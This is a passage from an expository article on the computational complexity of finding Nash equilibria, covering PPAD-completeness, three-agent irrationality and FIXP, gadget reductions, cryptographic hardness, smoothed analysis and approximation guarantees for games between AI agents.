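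The same argument works in higher dimensions, so finding an approximate equilibrium belongs to PPAD for any finite number of agents, as Roughgarden notes. The number of rooms grows exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy.

With only one unknown probability, an analyst could avoid the walk by repeatedly halving the interval. If one end is red and the other black, a red midpoint means the colour changes between the midpoint and the black end. This approach already fails with two unknowns. Goldberg cites a result by Hirsch and colleagues on methods that can only evaluate a map at chosen points. In two dimensions, the number of evaluations such a method needs to find an approximate fixed point can grow exponentially with the number of digits required.

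### Why the problem is not NP-complete

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. A typical example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. If the answer is yes, a setting that works is a short proof, but there is no obvious short proof of a "no" answer. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different.

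This approach is difficult to use for equilibria because every game has one, so the answer to whether one exists is never no. Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed that if finding an equilibrium were NP-hard in the usual sense, NP would equal coNP. Goldberg gives a short argument for this. Suppose there were a fast way to turn any formula into a game, and a fast way to read off from any equilibrium of that game whether the formula can be satisfied. If a formula couldn't be satisfied, its game would still have an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would serve as a proof. A checker could build the game from the formula, confirm that the strategies are in equilibrium, and read off the answer "no". Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof that it can't be satisfied, which would mean that NP = coNP.

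(The argument needs an equilibrium short enough to write down and check. Exact equilibria of two-agent games meet this condition, and so do suitably rounded approximate equilibria of larger ones.)

Goldberg says that complexity theorists consider NP = coNP almost as unlikely as P = NP, the claim that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Equilibria may still be hard to find, but the evidence for that has to come from other problems that always have a solution, such as End-of-the-Line. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with a particular property can be NP-complete, because the answer may be no.

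### What changes with three agents

Suppose two copies of a model each decide whether to use a server now or wait. A copy that waits gets a payoff of 1/2. A copy that uses the server gets 1 if the other copy waits and 0 if it doesn't. If the other copy uses the server with probability *p*, the average payoff from using it is 1 − *p*. This equals the payoff from waiting when *p* is 1/2, so it is an equilibrium for each copy to use the server with probability 1/2.

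With a third copy and a slightly larger server, using the server pays 0 only if both other copies use it too. If each copy uses it with probability *p*, the chance that both others do is *p*², so using it pays 1 − *p*² on average. The copies are indifferent when *p*² = 1/2, which makes *p* equal to 1/√2, or 0.7071…. This is the only equilibrium in which all three copies follow the same strategy, and its probability is irrational.

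With two agents, an agent's expected payoff is an average of numbers in the table, weighted by the other agent's probabilities. Solving for those probabilities takes only linear equations, so a game with whole-number payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions. Roughgarden adds that the number of digits in these fractions is polynomial in the size of the game. With three agents, the expected payoff contains products of two agents' probabilities, so support enumeration has to solve a system of polynomial equations even after a correct guess, and the steps of a Lemke–Howson path would no longer follow straight lines.

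The three copies also have simpler equilibria, such as two using the server while the third waits, but the three-player poker game in Nash's 1951 paper has only one equilibrium, and its probabilities are irrational. Equilibrium probabilities can't always be written with square roots. Goldberg notes that they may be solutions of polynomial equations whose degree (the highest power in the equation) is exponential in the number of actions. Adding a fourth agent doesn't introduce any new kind of number, because a construction by Bubelis turns any game with more than three agents into a three-agent game and preserves the algebraic properties of its equilibria.

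Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class *FIXP* in 2010 for problems of this kind. A problem belongs to FIXP if solving it amounts to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Nash's map is such a function. It computes expected payoffs by addition and multiplication, counts losses as zero by taking a maximum, and rescales the probabilities by division. Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more agents is FIXP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in the class. If the function may multiply computed quantities only by constants, the class shrinks to PPAD. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-agent game is therefore in PPAD, while Roughgarden describes the problem for three or more agents as apparently strictly harder than anything in PPAD.

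An analyst could respond by asking for a rounded answer, which could mean either an ε-approximate equilibrium with a tiny ε or a set of strategies whose probabilities are close to those of a true equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that in some three-agent games, even when ε is exponentially small, the probabilities in an ε-approximate equilibrium can be as far as possible from those in every true equilibrium. For example, an agent in the approximate equilibrium might always take an action that it never takes in any true equilibrium.

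Goldberg compares finding an equilibrium to finding a root of a polynomial of odd degree, a point where its graph crosses zero. A root always exists but may be irrational, so a natural substitute is a point where the polynomial is nearly zero. Such a point can be far from any root, because the graph can dip almost to zero, turn back, and cross only somewhere far away.

Multiplication makes this problem much worse in games. Squaring one half thirty times gives a number with more than 300 million zeros after the decimal point. A three-agent game with ordinary payoffs can encode a chain of products like this. The right action in the true equilibrium can then depend on a difference that small, which no practical test of unilateral gains would detect.

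Getting close to a true equilibrium is also hard in a way nobody fully understands. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that it is at least as hard as the *square-root sum problem*, the problem of deciding which of two sums of square roots is larger. For example, √10 + √11 is about 6.4789 and √5 + √18 is about 6.4787. Computing a few digits is enough to compare these two, but longer sums can be much closer, and nobody knows a good general limit on how many digits are needed. Researchers also don't know whether the square-root sum problem is in NP.

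Knowing that agents would gain very little by changing strategy may be enough to predict that they won't change, because agents that can't detect a gain have no reason to pursue it. But suppose an overseer has proved that no exact equilibrium of a three-agent game uses a forbidden action. Even if every agent's measured gain is almost zero, the overseer can't conclude that the agents aren't using that action.

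## Why no fast general method is expected

Path-following turns the search for an equilibrium into an End-of-the-Line puzzle, so finding an equilibrium is no harder than solving such a puzzle. The case against a fast general method rests on the converse, which Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. They showed how to turn any End-of-the-Line puzzle into a game whose equilibria all reveal a solution. The game is a network of simple agents, and in equilibrium their probabilities behave like the numbers in a computation. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore give a fast way to solve every End-of-the-Line puzzle and every other problem in PPAD.

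### Drawing the line inside a cube

The nodes of a puzzle are strings of zeros and ones, while an equilibrium consists of probabilities. The proof connects the two through a map of the kind in Brouwer's theorem, which moves the points of a cube. The cube is divided into tiny cells, each in one of four colours. Points in cells of the first three colours move a small step along the first, second and third axes respectively, and points in cells of the fourth colour move back along all three. These steps can cancel out only when all four kinds are combined, so the map can leave a point in place only close to a spot where all four colours meet.

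The line from the puzzle becomes a thin wire that winds through the cube. Cells of the first three colours surround the wire and shield it from the fourth colour, which fills the rest of the interior. The fourth colour touches the wire only where the wire stops, and each such spot is a solution of the puzzle. (The known start, 00…0, lies in a corner of the cube, where the colours of the faces cover it.)

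The cube has exponentially many cells, but nobody has to list them. A short program can use a cell's coordinates to work out which nodes a wire there would connect, then run the puzzle's two programs to check whether an arrow joins those nodes.

The proof uses three dimensions because wires in a flat square would sometimes have to cross, and the colours could all meet at a crossing. Goldberg describes a later trick by Chen and Deng that reconnects the wires at each crossing, so that a square is enough.

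### Agents that add

The next step is to build a game that computes this map. Each agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its probability of taking action 1 represents a number. Small groups of agents, called gadgets, do arithmetic on these numbers.

In the addition gadget, agents 1 and 2 hold the inputs *p*₁ and *p*₂, and agent 3 holds the output *p*₃. A fourth agent, *w*, goes between them. The payoffs of *w* and agent 3 are:

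| Agent | Payoff from action 0 | Payoff from action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | 1 for each of agents 1 and 2 that takes action 1 | 1 if agent 3 takes action 1, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | 1 if *w* takes action 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if *w* takes action 0, otherwise 0 |

On average, *w* earns *p*₁ + *p*₂ from action 0 and *p*₃ from action 1. Agent 3 does best by playing the opposite action to *w*. In every equilibrium, *p*₃ = min(1, *p*₁ + *p*₂), so agent 3's strategy represents the sum, capped at 1 because a probability can't be larger.

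To see why, suppose first that *p*₃ is too high. Since *p*₃ is at most 1, it must exceed *p*₁ + *p*₂. Action 1 then gives *w* a strictly higher payoff, so *w* plays it with certainty. This makes action 0 strictly better for agent 3, so *p*₃ is zero. But zero can't exceed *p*₁ + *p*₂, so *p*₃ can't be too high.

Now suppose that *p*₃ is too low, meaning below both 1 and *p*₁ + *p*₂. Then *w* takes action 0 for certain, so agent 3 does strictly better with action 1. Hence *p*₃ equals 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is below 1.

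With inputs of 0.2 and 0.5, for example, the only equilibrium value of *p*₃ is 0.7. Both actions then give *w* a payoff of 0.7, so *w* is willing to take each half the time, and this in turn keeps agent 3 willing to randomise. The equation holds because any other value would give an agent a reason to change its strategy, not because any agent calculates the sum.

The payoffs of agents 1 and 2 don't depend on *w* or agent 3, so the gadget doesn't affect how its inputs play. Agent 3 can in turn be an input to other gadgets, so gadgets can form a large network.

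Changing what *w* earns from action 0 gives other operations. If action 0 earns *w* 1 only when agents 1 and 2 both take action 1, its average payoff from action 0 is *p*₁ × *p*₂, and agent 3's probability of taking action 1 equals that product. Logical operations are even simpler. An agent with two other agents as inputs can earn 1/4 from action 0, and from action 1 earn 1/2 for each input that takes action 1. If the inputs don't randomize, the agent takes action 1 exactly when at least one of them does, so it computes "or". Raising the 1/4 to 3/4 makes it compute "and".

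### Ties, errors and closing the loop

The network has to compare numbers to determine which cell a point is in. An agent that earns *p*₁ from action 1 and *p*₂ from action 0 will take action 1 if *p*₁ is larger and action 0 if *p*₂ is larger. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, it may take either action or randomize between them.

No gadget can avoid this weakness. Suppose a comparator always took action 1 when its input was above one half and action 0 otherwise, even at exactly one half. Let the agent that sets the input earn 1 for playing the opposite of the comparator. If the input were one half or less, the comparator would take action 0, and the agent would raise the input to 1. If the input were above one half, the comparator would take action 1, and the agent would lower the input to 0. The game would have no equilibrium, but Nash's theorem guarantees that it has one.

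Daskalakis and colleagues deal with ties by evaluating the map at 41 × 41 × 41 = 68,921 points packed closely together and averaging the results. They space the points so that at most 5,043 can lie near a tie, too few to distort the average.

They also have to allow for approximate equilibria. If every action an agent uses comes within ε of its best action, the addition gadget's output can be off by up to ε, and the errors build up from one gadget to the next. The original proof therefore works only for an exponentially small ε. (Later work, which matters for noisy games below, relaxed this.)

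Three agents' probabilities are the coordinates of a point, and the rest of the network computes the step that the map takes from there. The last gadgets feed this step back, requiring each coordinate to equal itself plus its share of the step. In equilibrium the step must therefore be almost zero, so the point lies next to a spot where all four colours meet, and that spot is the end of a line. Anyone who knows the equilibrium can read the solution off the binary digits of the three probabilities.

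Nash used Brouwer's theorem to prove that equilibria exist. The construction also shows that equilibria can encode the fixed points of the maps Brouwer's theorem covers, so finding an equilibrium and finding a fixed point are equally hard. Nash's reliance on fixed points therefore reflects the problem itself, not just his method of proof.

### Folding the network into a few players

Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in graphical games where each of the many agents has only two actions and at most three neighbours. This case is the closest to a fleet of AI agents, because the difficulty comes entirely from how simple agents affect one another.

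To show that games with few agents are also hard, the proof assigns the network's agents to a handful of new players, who act as their representatives. A representative's action names one of its agents and an action for that agent, such as "agent 17 takes action 1". If the other representatives happen to name the agents that affect agent 17, the representative earns what agent 17 would have earned. Suppose the representative names agent 17 with a total probability of 0.004 and chooses "agent 17 takes action 1" with probability 0.003. Agent 17's probability of taking action 1 is then 0.003/0.004, or 0.75.

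Because a representative names only one agent at a time, two agents need different representatives if they interact or if they both affect a third agent. Assigning representatives is a colouring problem, with one colour for each representative.

A representative could also ruin the scheme by naming only its most profitable agents. To prevent this, the representatives play a second game in pairs for much higher stakes. Each representative numbers its agents, and one player in each pair, the pursuer, wins a large amount from the other, the evader, whenever they name agents with the same number. The evader would switch to any number the pursuer neglected, and the pursuer would switch to any number the evader favoured, so in equilibrium both spread their choices almost evenly over their agents. The result of this second game doesn't depend on which action a representative picks for the agent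 it names, so the original payoffs still determine that action.

With three neighbours per agent, the general recipe needs up to ten representatives. Adding agents that copy the numbers of others makes the colouring easier, and the first version of the proof used only four representatives. As Chen and colleagues recount, two teams then independently reduced this to three, but the colouring step failed with only two representatives.

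Many researchers had expected two-agent games to be easier. An equilibrium of such a game can be written using only fractions, and Khachiyan's 1979 method for linear programming solves in polynomial time the special case in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Daskalakis and colleagues had themselves conjectured that a fast method existed for two agents. A few months after their proof circulated, Chen and Deng showed that the two-agent problem is also PPAD-complete.

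Two agents are enough because the network needs only sums, comparisons and multiplication by constants, and never has to multiply two computed numbers. In a sum, agents 1 and 2 contribute to *w*'s payoff separately, so one representative can act for both. It names agent 1 on some occasions and agent 2 on others, and the contributions add up on average. A product would require it to name both at once. Without products, adding a few extra agents splits the network into two groups, with each agent affecting only members of the other group. One representative can then act for each group. Daskalakis and colleagues give this derivation. Chen and Deng's own proof goes directly from the map to a two-agent game.

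The folding keeps the game to a manageable size. A full payoff table for a thousand agents with two actions each would have about 10³⁰⁴ entries. A table for four representatives with 500 actions each has 250 billion entries, and one for two representatives with 1,000 actions each has 2 million.

Goldberg cites a result by Daskalakis and others that finding approximate equilibria of most standard kinds of succinct game, including graphical and polymatrix games, reduces to the two-agent problem. For these games, adding agents makes the equivalent two-agent game larger but doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class. An analyst who replaced a large fleet with two complicated agents would still face the same kind of search.

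### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular game is hard, and fast methods could still exist for most games people care about.

It is also conditional, because nobody has proved that the problems in PPAD are hard. If P equalled NP, all of them would have fast solutions. PPAD could be easy even if P and NP differ, so assuming that it is hard is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, partly for this reason and partly because researchers know only a handful of PPAD-complete problems but thousands of NP-complete ones.

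One reason to believe that PPAD is hard is that the two programs in an End-of-the-Line puzzle can be anything, and arbitrary programs seem difficult to analyse. Query bounds also support this belief, since a method that can only run the programs, without studying their code, provably needs exponential time. But a method that studies the code could in principle do better, so these bounds don't prove that PPAD is hard.

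### Evidence from cryptography

Cryptographers have supplied a different kind of evidence. They use problems that people already trust to be hard, because the security of encryption depends on them, to build lines whose ends are hard to find. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work.

The usual starting point is a line with a program that checks whether a given node is at a given position on it. Each node can then record the state of a long computation after a certain number of steps, so following the line means carrying out the computation. If the computation has no shortcut, there is also no shortcut to the end of the line. Further reductions turn such a line into an ordinary End-of-the-Line puzzle.

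Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen (2015) used this approach to show that PPAD is hard on average under two assumptions. The first is that certain functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The second is that secure *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists, which means programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. The second assumption is strong, and later researchers looked for ways to avoid it.

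One replacement is repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number whose prime factors are secret, and repeating the process on the remainder. Without the factors, nobody knows how to get the result of a very large number of squarings much faster than by doing them one after another. Choudhuri and colleagues (2019) built hard lines from this computation, in an idealised setting where everyone has access to a perfectly random function.

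Other constructions use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Jawale and colleagues (2021) relied on *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering secret numbers from linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random mistakes. They had to assume that this problem stays hard even for methods allowed much more than polynomial time. Choudhuri (2026) based average-case hardness on the *short integer solution* problem, which is to find small whole-number multiples of random lists of numbers that add up to zero in modular arithmetic. According to Batziou and colleagues, this construction doesn't rely on public-key encryption.

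Most of these results also cover a restricted version of the puzzle, which has a single line and a counter that rises at every step. So knowing the distance from the start is not enough to find the end quickly.

The assumptions are all unproven, and all would fail if P equalled NP. But they differ, so a breakthrough against one would not necessarily undermine the rest. A fast general method for computing equilibria, however, would break all of these constructions at once.

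Average-case hardness also provides a procedure for generating hard puzzles at random, and the gadgets turn each puzzle into a game. Somebody who controls the agents' payoffs could therefore, in principle, deliberately create a game that an overseer can't solve. Such a game would have to contain a whole cryptographic computation, so it would be large, intricate and unlikely to arise by accident.

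### Random games

The natural objection to this argument is that the hard games are artificial. Their many payoffs fit together exactly, and there is no particular reason to expect the same of the payoffs for agents that share servers or negotiate contracts.

Games with random payoffs are often easy to solve. Suppose two agents have *n* actions each and every payoff is an independent random number. A pair of actions is an equilibrium if each action is the best reply to the other, which happens with probability 1/*n*². There are *n*² pairs, so the average number of such equilibria is exactly one. For large *n*, the chance of having none is about 37 per cent, so checking every pair finds an equilibrium in about 63 per cent of random games.

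Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed that most random two-player games have an equilibrium with small supports, meaning that each player randomizes over only a few actions. On these games, a search that tries small supports first very probably finishes in polynomial time. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham tested a similar search on many families of computer-generated games and found that it often outperformed the Lemke–Howson algorithm.

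These successes depend on a payoff table small enough to search. Fifty agents with two actions each have 2⁵⁰ combinations of actions. If the payoffs are random, each combination is an equilibrium with probability 1/2⁵⁰, so there is again one equilibrium on average. But the list of combinations to search is as long as the payoff table, which is too large to write down.

Independent random payoffs are also a poor model of most real situations. In the server game, an agent's cost changes by exactly 1 when another agent joins its server, whereas in a random game it could change to anything. Regularities like this can make a game much easier to solve, as in the server game, but others, like those in the gadgets, can make it much harder. Hard games don't need elaborate payoffs. Goldberg reports that two-agent games stay PPAD-complete when every payoff is 0 or 1. They also stay PPAD-complete when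 each row and column of the payoff table has at most ten nonzero entries.

### Noisy games

A better model might be a structured game with slightly random payoffs. Spielman and Teng developed *smoothed analysis* for such cases. An adversary picks the worst input it can, and then small random noise changes the numbers. A method counts as fast if, for every input the adversary could pick, its average running time over the noise is polynomial in the input size and in the inverse of the noise level.

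Spielman and Teng used smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, even though it takes exponentially long on some carefully designed inputs. Adding slight random noise to those inputs disrupts the structure that makes the method slow. The Lemke–Howson algorithm resembles the simplex method and has similar bad cases, so many people hoped the same explanation would apply to it.

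Chen and colleagues showed that adding small random noise to a game's payoffs almost certainly doesn't make equilibria fast to compute in general. Noise has the same effect as errors in estimated payoffs. If it changes no payoff by more than 0.001, an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 0.002-approximate equilibrium of the original. A fast method for noisy games could therefore approximate equilibria quickly in any game, by adding noise and solving the result, and a fast way to do that almost certainly doesn't exist.

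Chen and colleagues had already proved that, for two agents with *n* actions each, this kind of approximation is PPAD-complete when ε is as small as 1/*n*ᶜ, for any fixed *c* above zero. So no method for two-agent games, including Lemke–Howson, is fast in the smoothed sense unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm.

If PPAD is hard, some games are surrounded by others that are just as hard on average. This rules out one version of the worst-case objection, that hard games are isolated accidents which small changes to the payoffs would remove. The result for random games still holds because their payoffs are entirely random, which leaves no structure.

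Neither result describes the games that arise in practice, which are not purely random or chosen by an adversary. Daskalakis and colleagues note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm appears efficient in practice, despite taking exponential time in the worst case. But no one has proved which features of real games account for this, or whether games between AI agents share them.

An analyst can still run a solver on the game at hand with a time limit. If the solver finishes, its solution is easy to check, and worst-case difficulty no longer matters for that game. If it runs out of time, the analyst learns only that this method was too slow, because an equilibrium exists either way. Even after a success, a new version of one agent or a new rule for sharing the servers creates a different game, on which the same solver may not finish.

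## Settling for an approximate equilibrium

An analyst whose solver runs out of time can settle for an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. A larger ε is easier to reach but gives a weaker prediction. For two agents, fast methods guarantee an ε of about 0.31. The guarantee gets worse with each added agent, and a result from October 2026 suggests that, for any given ε below 1, fast methods can no longer guarantee it once there are enough agents.

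### What a given ε allows

At ε = 0.3, an agent may be giving up 30 per cent of its payoff range. Suppose two AI agents negotiate a contract worth between nothing and $1 million to each side. Their strategies can be a 0.3-approximate equilibrium even if one agent could earn $300,000 more by switching to another strategy. An agent that tries alternatives may well find such an improvement and switch, so the prediction that it will keep its current strategy would be wrong.

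Because ε limits only the average loss, it also allows occasional large mistakes. At ε = 0.3, an agent can take its worst action 30 per cent of the time, even if it loses the whole payoff range each time it does so. An overseer worried about one harmful action would need a stricter approximation, called *well-supported*, in which every action an agent uses has an expected payoff within ε of its best action's.

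The meaning of ε also depends on the most extreme payoffs in the table. Suppose the negotiating agents could lose $100 million in some unlikely combination of actions. The contract's $1 million then takes up only about 1 per cent of the payoff scale, so ordinary bargaining mistakes of any size would be consistent with ε = 0.01.

When each agent has two actions, an analyst learns nothing from an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.5. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin takes its better action half the time, so it loses at most half the difference between the two actions' payoffs. If every agent does this, the result is a 0.5-approximate equilibrium whatever the payoffs are.

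A method's guaranteed ε is a worst case over all games. Once the method has returned a set of strategies, the analyst can compute the most each agent could gain by changing only its own strategy, which may be much less than ε.

### Short lists of actions

In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that every two-agent game has an approximate equilibrium in which each agent randomises over a short list of actions. Roughgarden outlines the argument:

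1. Take an exact equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem.
2. Draw *k* actions at random from each agent's equilibrium strategy, allowing repeats.
3. Replace each strategy with its sample, so that an action drawn three times gets probability 3/*k*.
4. Each action's expected payoff against the sample is an average of *k* random draws, so for large *k* it is close to its payoff against the original strategy. Suppose every such payoff is off by at most ε/2.
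5. Every action in an agent's sample was a best response in the exact equilibrium. Its payoff has fallen by at most ε/2, and no other action's payoff has risen by more than ε/2, so it is still within ε of the best.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a value of *k* that is large enough. The chance that one action's average is off by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−*k*ε²/2). If each agent has *n* actions, there are 2*n* averages to get right. The chance that any of them is wrong is below 1 once

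*k* > 2 ln(4*n*)/ε²

At least one sample then gets all of them right, which proves that the short lists exist. For *n* = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, this gives *k* = 67. (The usual statement of the theorem has a looser bound, 12 ln *n*/ε², which gives 332.) Doubling the number of actions to 2,000 adds only five or six draws.

The proof starts from an exact equilibrium, which the analyst doesn't have. But the analyst can try every pair of lists and check each one. There are at most *n*ᵏ lists per agent, and *k* grows like (log *n*)/ε², so the search takes about

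*n* to the power (log *n*)/ε²

steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For any fixed ε, that is quasi-polynomial time.

With 1,000 actions and lists of 67, this search is still far too slow to run. Each agent has about 10¹⁰⁷ possible lists, which gives about 10²¹⁵ pairs to check, compared with about 10⁶⁰⁰ guesses to find the supports of an exact equilibrium. The result matters mainly because it limits how hard the problem can be. If finding approximate equilibria at some fixed ε were PPAD-complete for two-agent games, the same search would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time.

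### Whether a faster search is possible

To show that quasi-polynomial time is necessary, researchers need an assumption about how long problems in PPAD take. The usual one, *PPAD-ETH*, is that solving an End-of-the-Line puzzle takes time roughly exponential in the length of its two programs. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, under this assumption, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-agent game with *n* actions takes about *n* to the power log *n* steps for some fixed ε above zero. The sampling search is therefore close to the best possible for that ε. Because that ε is small and unspecified, the theorem does not rule out fast methods for larger values.

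*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) describes one way to get a bound of this size, called *birthday repetition*. It starts with a network that has *m* simple agents on each of two sides. Each agent has two actions and at most three neighbours. A further assumption is that approximating an equilibrium of this network takes about 2ᵐ steps, even if a small fraction of the agents may behave arbitrarily. Two new players then take over the network, one for each side. In a single action, a new player picks a block of simple agents and chooses an action for each of them.

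The new players' payoffs can reflect the network only if their two blocks usually have a link between them. Blocks of about √*m* agents are large enough to make a link likely, for much the same reason that a room of 23 people probably contains two with the same birthday. Each new player then has about 2 to the power √*m* actions, ignoring smaller factors. If we call this number *N*, then *m* is about (log *N*)², so the 2ᵐ steps for the network are about *N* to the power log *N* steps for the two-player game.

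The sampling search's running time has ε² in the denominator of its exponent, so halving ε quadruples the exponent. Earlier lower bounds showed only that the exponent must roughly double. Golowich proved that the quadrupling is essentially unavoidable for any algorithm, as long as ε shrinks towards zero but stays well above 1/√*N*.

The older argument falls short because smaller blocks share fewer links, which makes the payoffs from the network too small to detect at a given ε. Golowich gives one player large blocks and the other small ones, so that each pair of blocks still shares a few links. Allowing every choice of actions for a large block would give the first player too many actions, so that player may use only a carefully chosen subset. Mixtures of the actions in this subset can still represent any strategies for the simple agents, on a reduced scale.

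### Guarantees from fast methods

For larger ε, simple methods are enough. With two agents, a three-step method guarantees ε = 0.5. It picks any action for the first agent, finds the second agent's best response to it, and then finds the first agent's best response to that. The first agent plays each of its two actions half the time, and the second always plays its one action.

The first agent plays a best response half the time, so it can gain at most 1/2 by switching actions. The second agent's action is a best response to the first agent's original action. Another action could do better only in the other half of cases, so this agent can also gain at most 1/2.

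In the game from von Stengel with actions A, B and C for the first agent and X and Y for the second, suppose we start with C. The second agent's best response is X, and the first agent's best response to X is A. Against X, mixing A and C equally earns the first agent 1.5 on average, while A alone would earn 3. Switching to A would therefore gain it 1.5, which is 0.25 when its payoffs, which range from 0 to 6, are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second agent can't gain by switching. This result is better than the guarantee, as anyone can check.

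Better methods have slowly lowered the guarantee for two agents, as Deng and colleagues recount. Tsaknakis and Spirakis reached 0.3393 in 2008 by treating the search as an optimisation problem that minimises the larger of the two agents' gains. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis refined this approach and reached 1/3 in 2023. In October 2026, Li and Li reported about 0.3095. These figures, and the guarantee of 1/2 for three agents, allow an arbitrarily small extra error. Nobody knows how much further the guarantee can fall before it meets Rubinstein's lower bound.

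*Discovering expert-level Nash equilibrium algorithms with large language models* (Li, Li and Deng, 2026) presents an algorithm, found with a language model, that guarantees an approximation of 1/2 for three agents. Language models can usefully propose such methods because a proof of the guarantee shows that a method works, wherever the idea came from.

Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha found a way to extend a guarantee to one more agent. If a fast method guarantees α for *r* agents, their procedure gives the new agent an arbitrary placeholder action, runs the method on the others, and then finds the new agent's best response to their strategies. The new agent plays the placeholder with probability *p* and the best response otherwise.

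The new agent can gain at most *p*, because it loses something only when it plays the placeholder. Each of the others can gain at most α while the placeholder is in use and at most 1 otherwise, so its average gain is at most *p*α + (1 − *p*). The two limits are equal when *p* is 1/(2 − α), which is the guarantee for *r* + 1 agents. Repeating this step from 1/2 for three agents gives 2/3 for four, 3/4 for five, and so on.

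| Number of agents | ε that a fast method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.98 |

Any set of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium, so the guarantee for fifty agents rules out almost nothing. In the construction, the fiftieth agent plays its arbitrary placeholder strategy about 98 per cent of the time. The construction is also "fast" only in the sense that its running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which for fifty agents is already too large to write down.

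Structure in the payoffs can prevent this decline. Deng and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Deligkas, Fearnley, Savani and Spirakis for polymatrix games, where each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games with other agents. The method guarantees an ε just over 1/2 for any number of agents. In general games, no one had found a single ε below 1 that fast methods could guarantee for every fixed number of agents.

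### Why the guarantees approach 1

Deng and colleagues gave strong evidence in October 2026 that no such ε exists. They proved, assuming PPAD-ETH, that for every fixed ε below 1 there is a fixed number of agents *C* for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. This holds even if all payoffs are 0 or 1 and the agents are interchangeable.

Their proof converts a two-agent game in which good approximations are hard to find into a game with many agents in which even poor approximations are hard to find. Every agent in the large game has the same actions and payoff rule:

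1. Each agent chooses a list of *proposals*, one for each round. A proposal names one action for each of the two original agents, such as "A and X". All agents choose their lists at the same time.
2. In each round, the payoff rule counts how often the current proposals name each original action. These frequencies give a mixed strategy for each of the two original agents.
3. The rule scores a proposal by the average payoff that its two actions would earn in the original game against those strategies.
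4. Every list starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the rule reduces the weights of lists with low-scoring proposals until the total weight has fallen by a fixed percentage. Lists count in later rounds only in proportion to their remaining weight.
5. After the last round, an agent earns 1 if its list never lost any weight, and 0 otherwise.

If the total weight falls by 2.5 per cent per round, slightly less than a quarter of it is left after 55 rounds. An agent that earns 1 still has its full weight, so at most a quarter of the agents can earn 1, whatever strategies they use.

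Anyone who finds a 0.5-approximate equilibrium of the large game can use it to get a solution of the original game. They average the agents' mixed strategies and run the same 55 rounds on the average. In each round, they test whether at least 95 per cent of the remaining weight is on proposals that score within 0.02 of the highest possible score.

If a round passes the test, its frequencies form a good approximate equilibrium of the original game. At most 5 per cent of the weight is on proposals that could reduce an original agent's payoff by up to 1. The rest reduce it by at most 0.04, because a score is an average over two agents. No original agent can therefore gain more than 0.09 by changing its strategy.

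If every round fails, more than 5 per cent of the weight is always on clearly worse proposals. The rule removes only 2.5 per cent, so it never has to reduce the weight of a list that contains the highest-scoring proposal in every round. An agent that switched to this list would very probably earn 1, because with enough agents the frequencies of their random choices are close to the averages. With a large enough *C*, every agent could expect to earn more than 3/4 by switching.

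The agents earn at most 1/4 on average, so if every round failed the test, their average gain from switching would be more than 1/2. That can't happen in a 0.5-approximate equilibrium, so at least one round must pass. A 0.5-approximate equilibrium of the large game therefore always yields a 0.09-approximate equilibrium of the original. With more rounds and agents, the same argument works for any fixed ε below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99.

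The argument uses only the average gain, so it still works if some agents are far from best responding. Suppose half the agents behave arbitrarily and the other half have gains of at most 0.9. The average gain is then at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. With enough rounds and agents, failing every test would push the average above 0.95, so the strategies still reveal a solution of the original game. An overseer who required only half the agents to have roughly settled down would still face a hard search in general.

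The conversion takes polynomial time and needs no unproven assumption. So if fast methods could guarantee even ε = 0.99 for every fixed number of agents, they could also guarantee 0.01, or any other fixed ε above zero, for every fixed number of agents.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, helped Deng and colleagues find and simplify this proof. The researchers say they checked it themselves. Golowich credits GPT-5.6 Sol with generating the results on small ε.

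### How many agents and how many actions

For each ε, the theorem holds with a fixed number of agents, but for the values above, the proof's formulas give a number greater than 10³⁰⁰. Other choices lower this number but leave it astronomically large. So the theorem doesn't show that an equilibrium with ε = 0.5 is intractable to compute for fifty agents, though no known fast method is guaranteed to find one in general.

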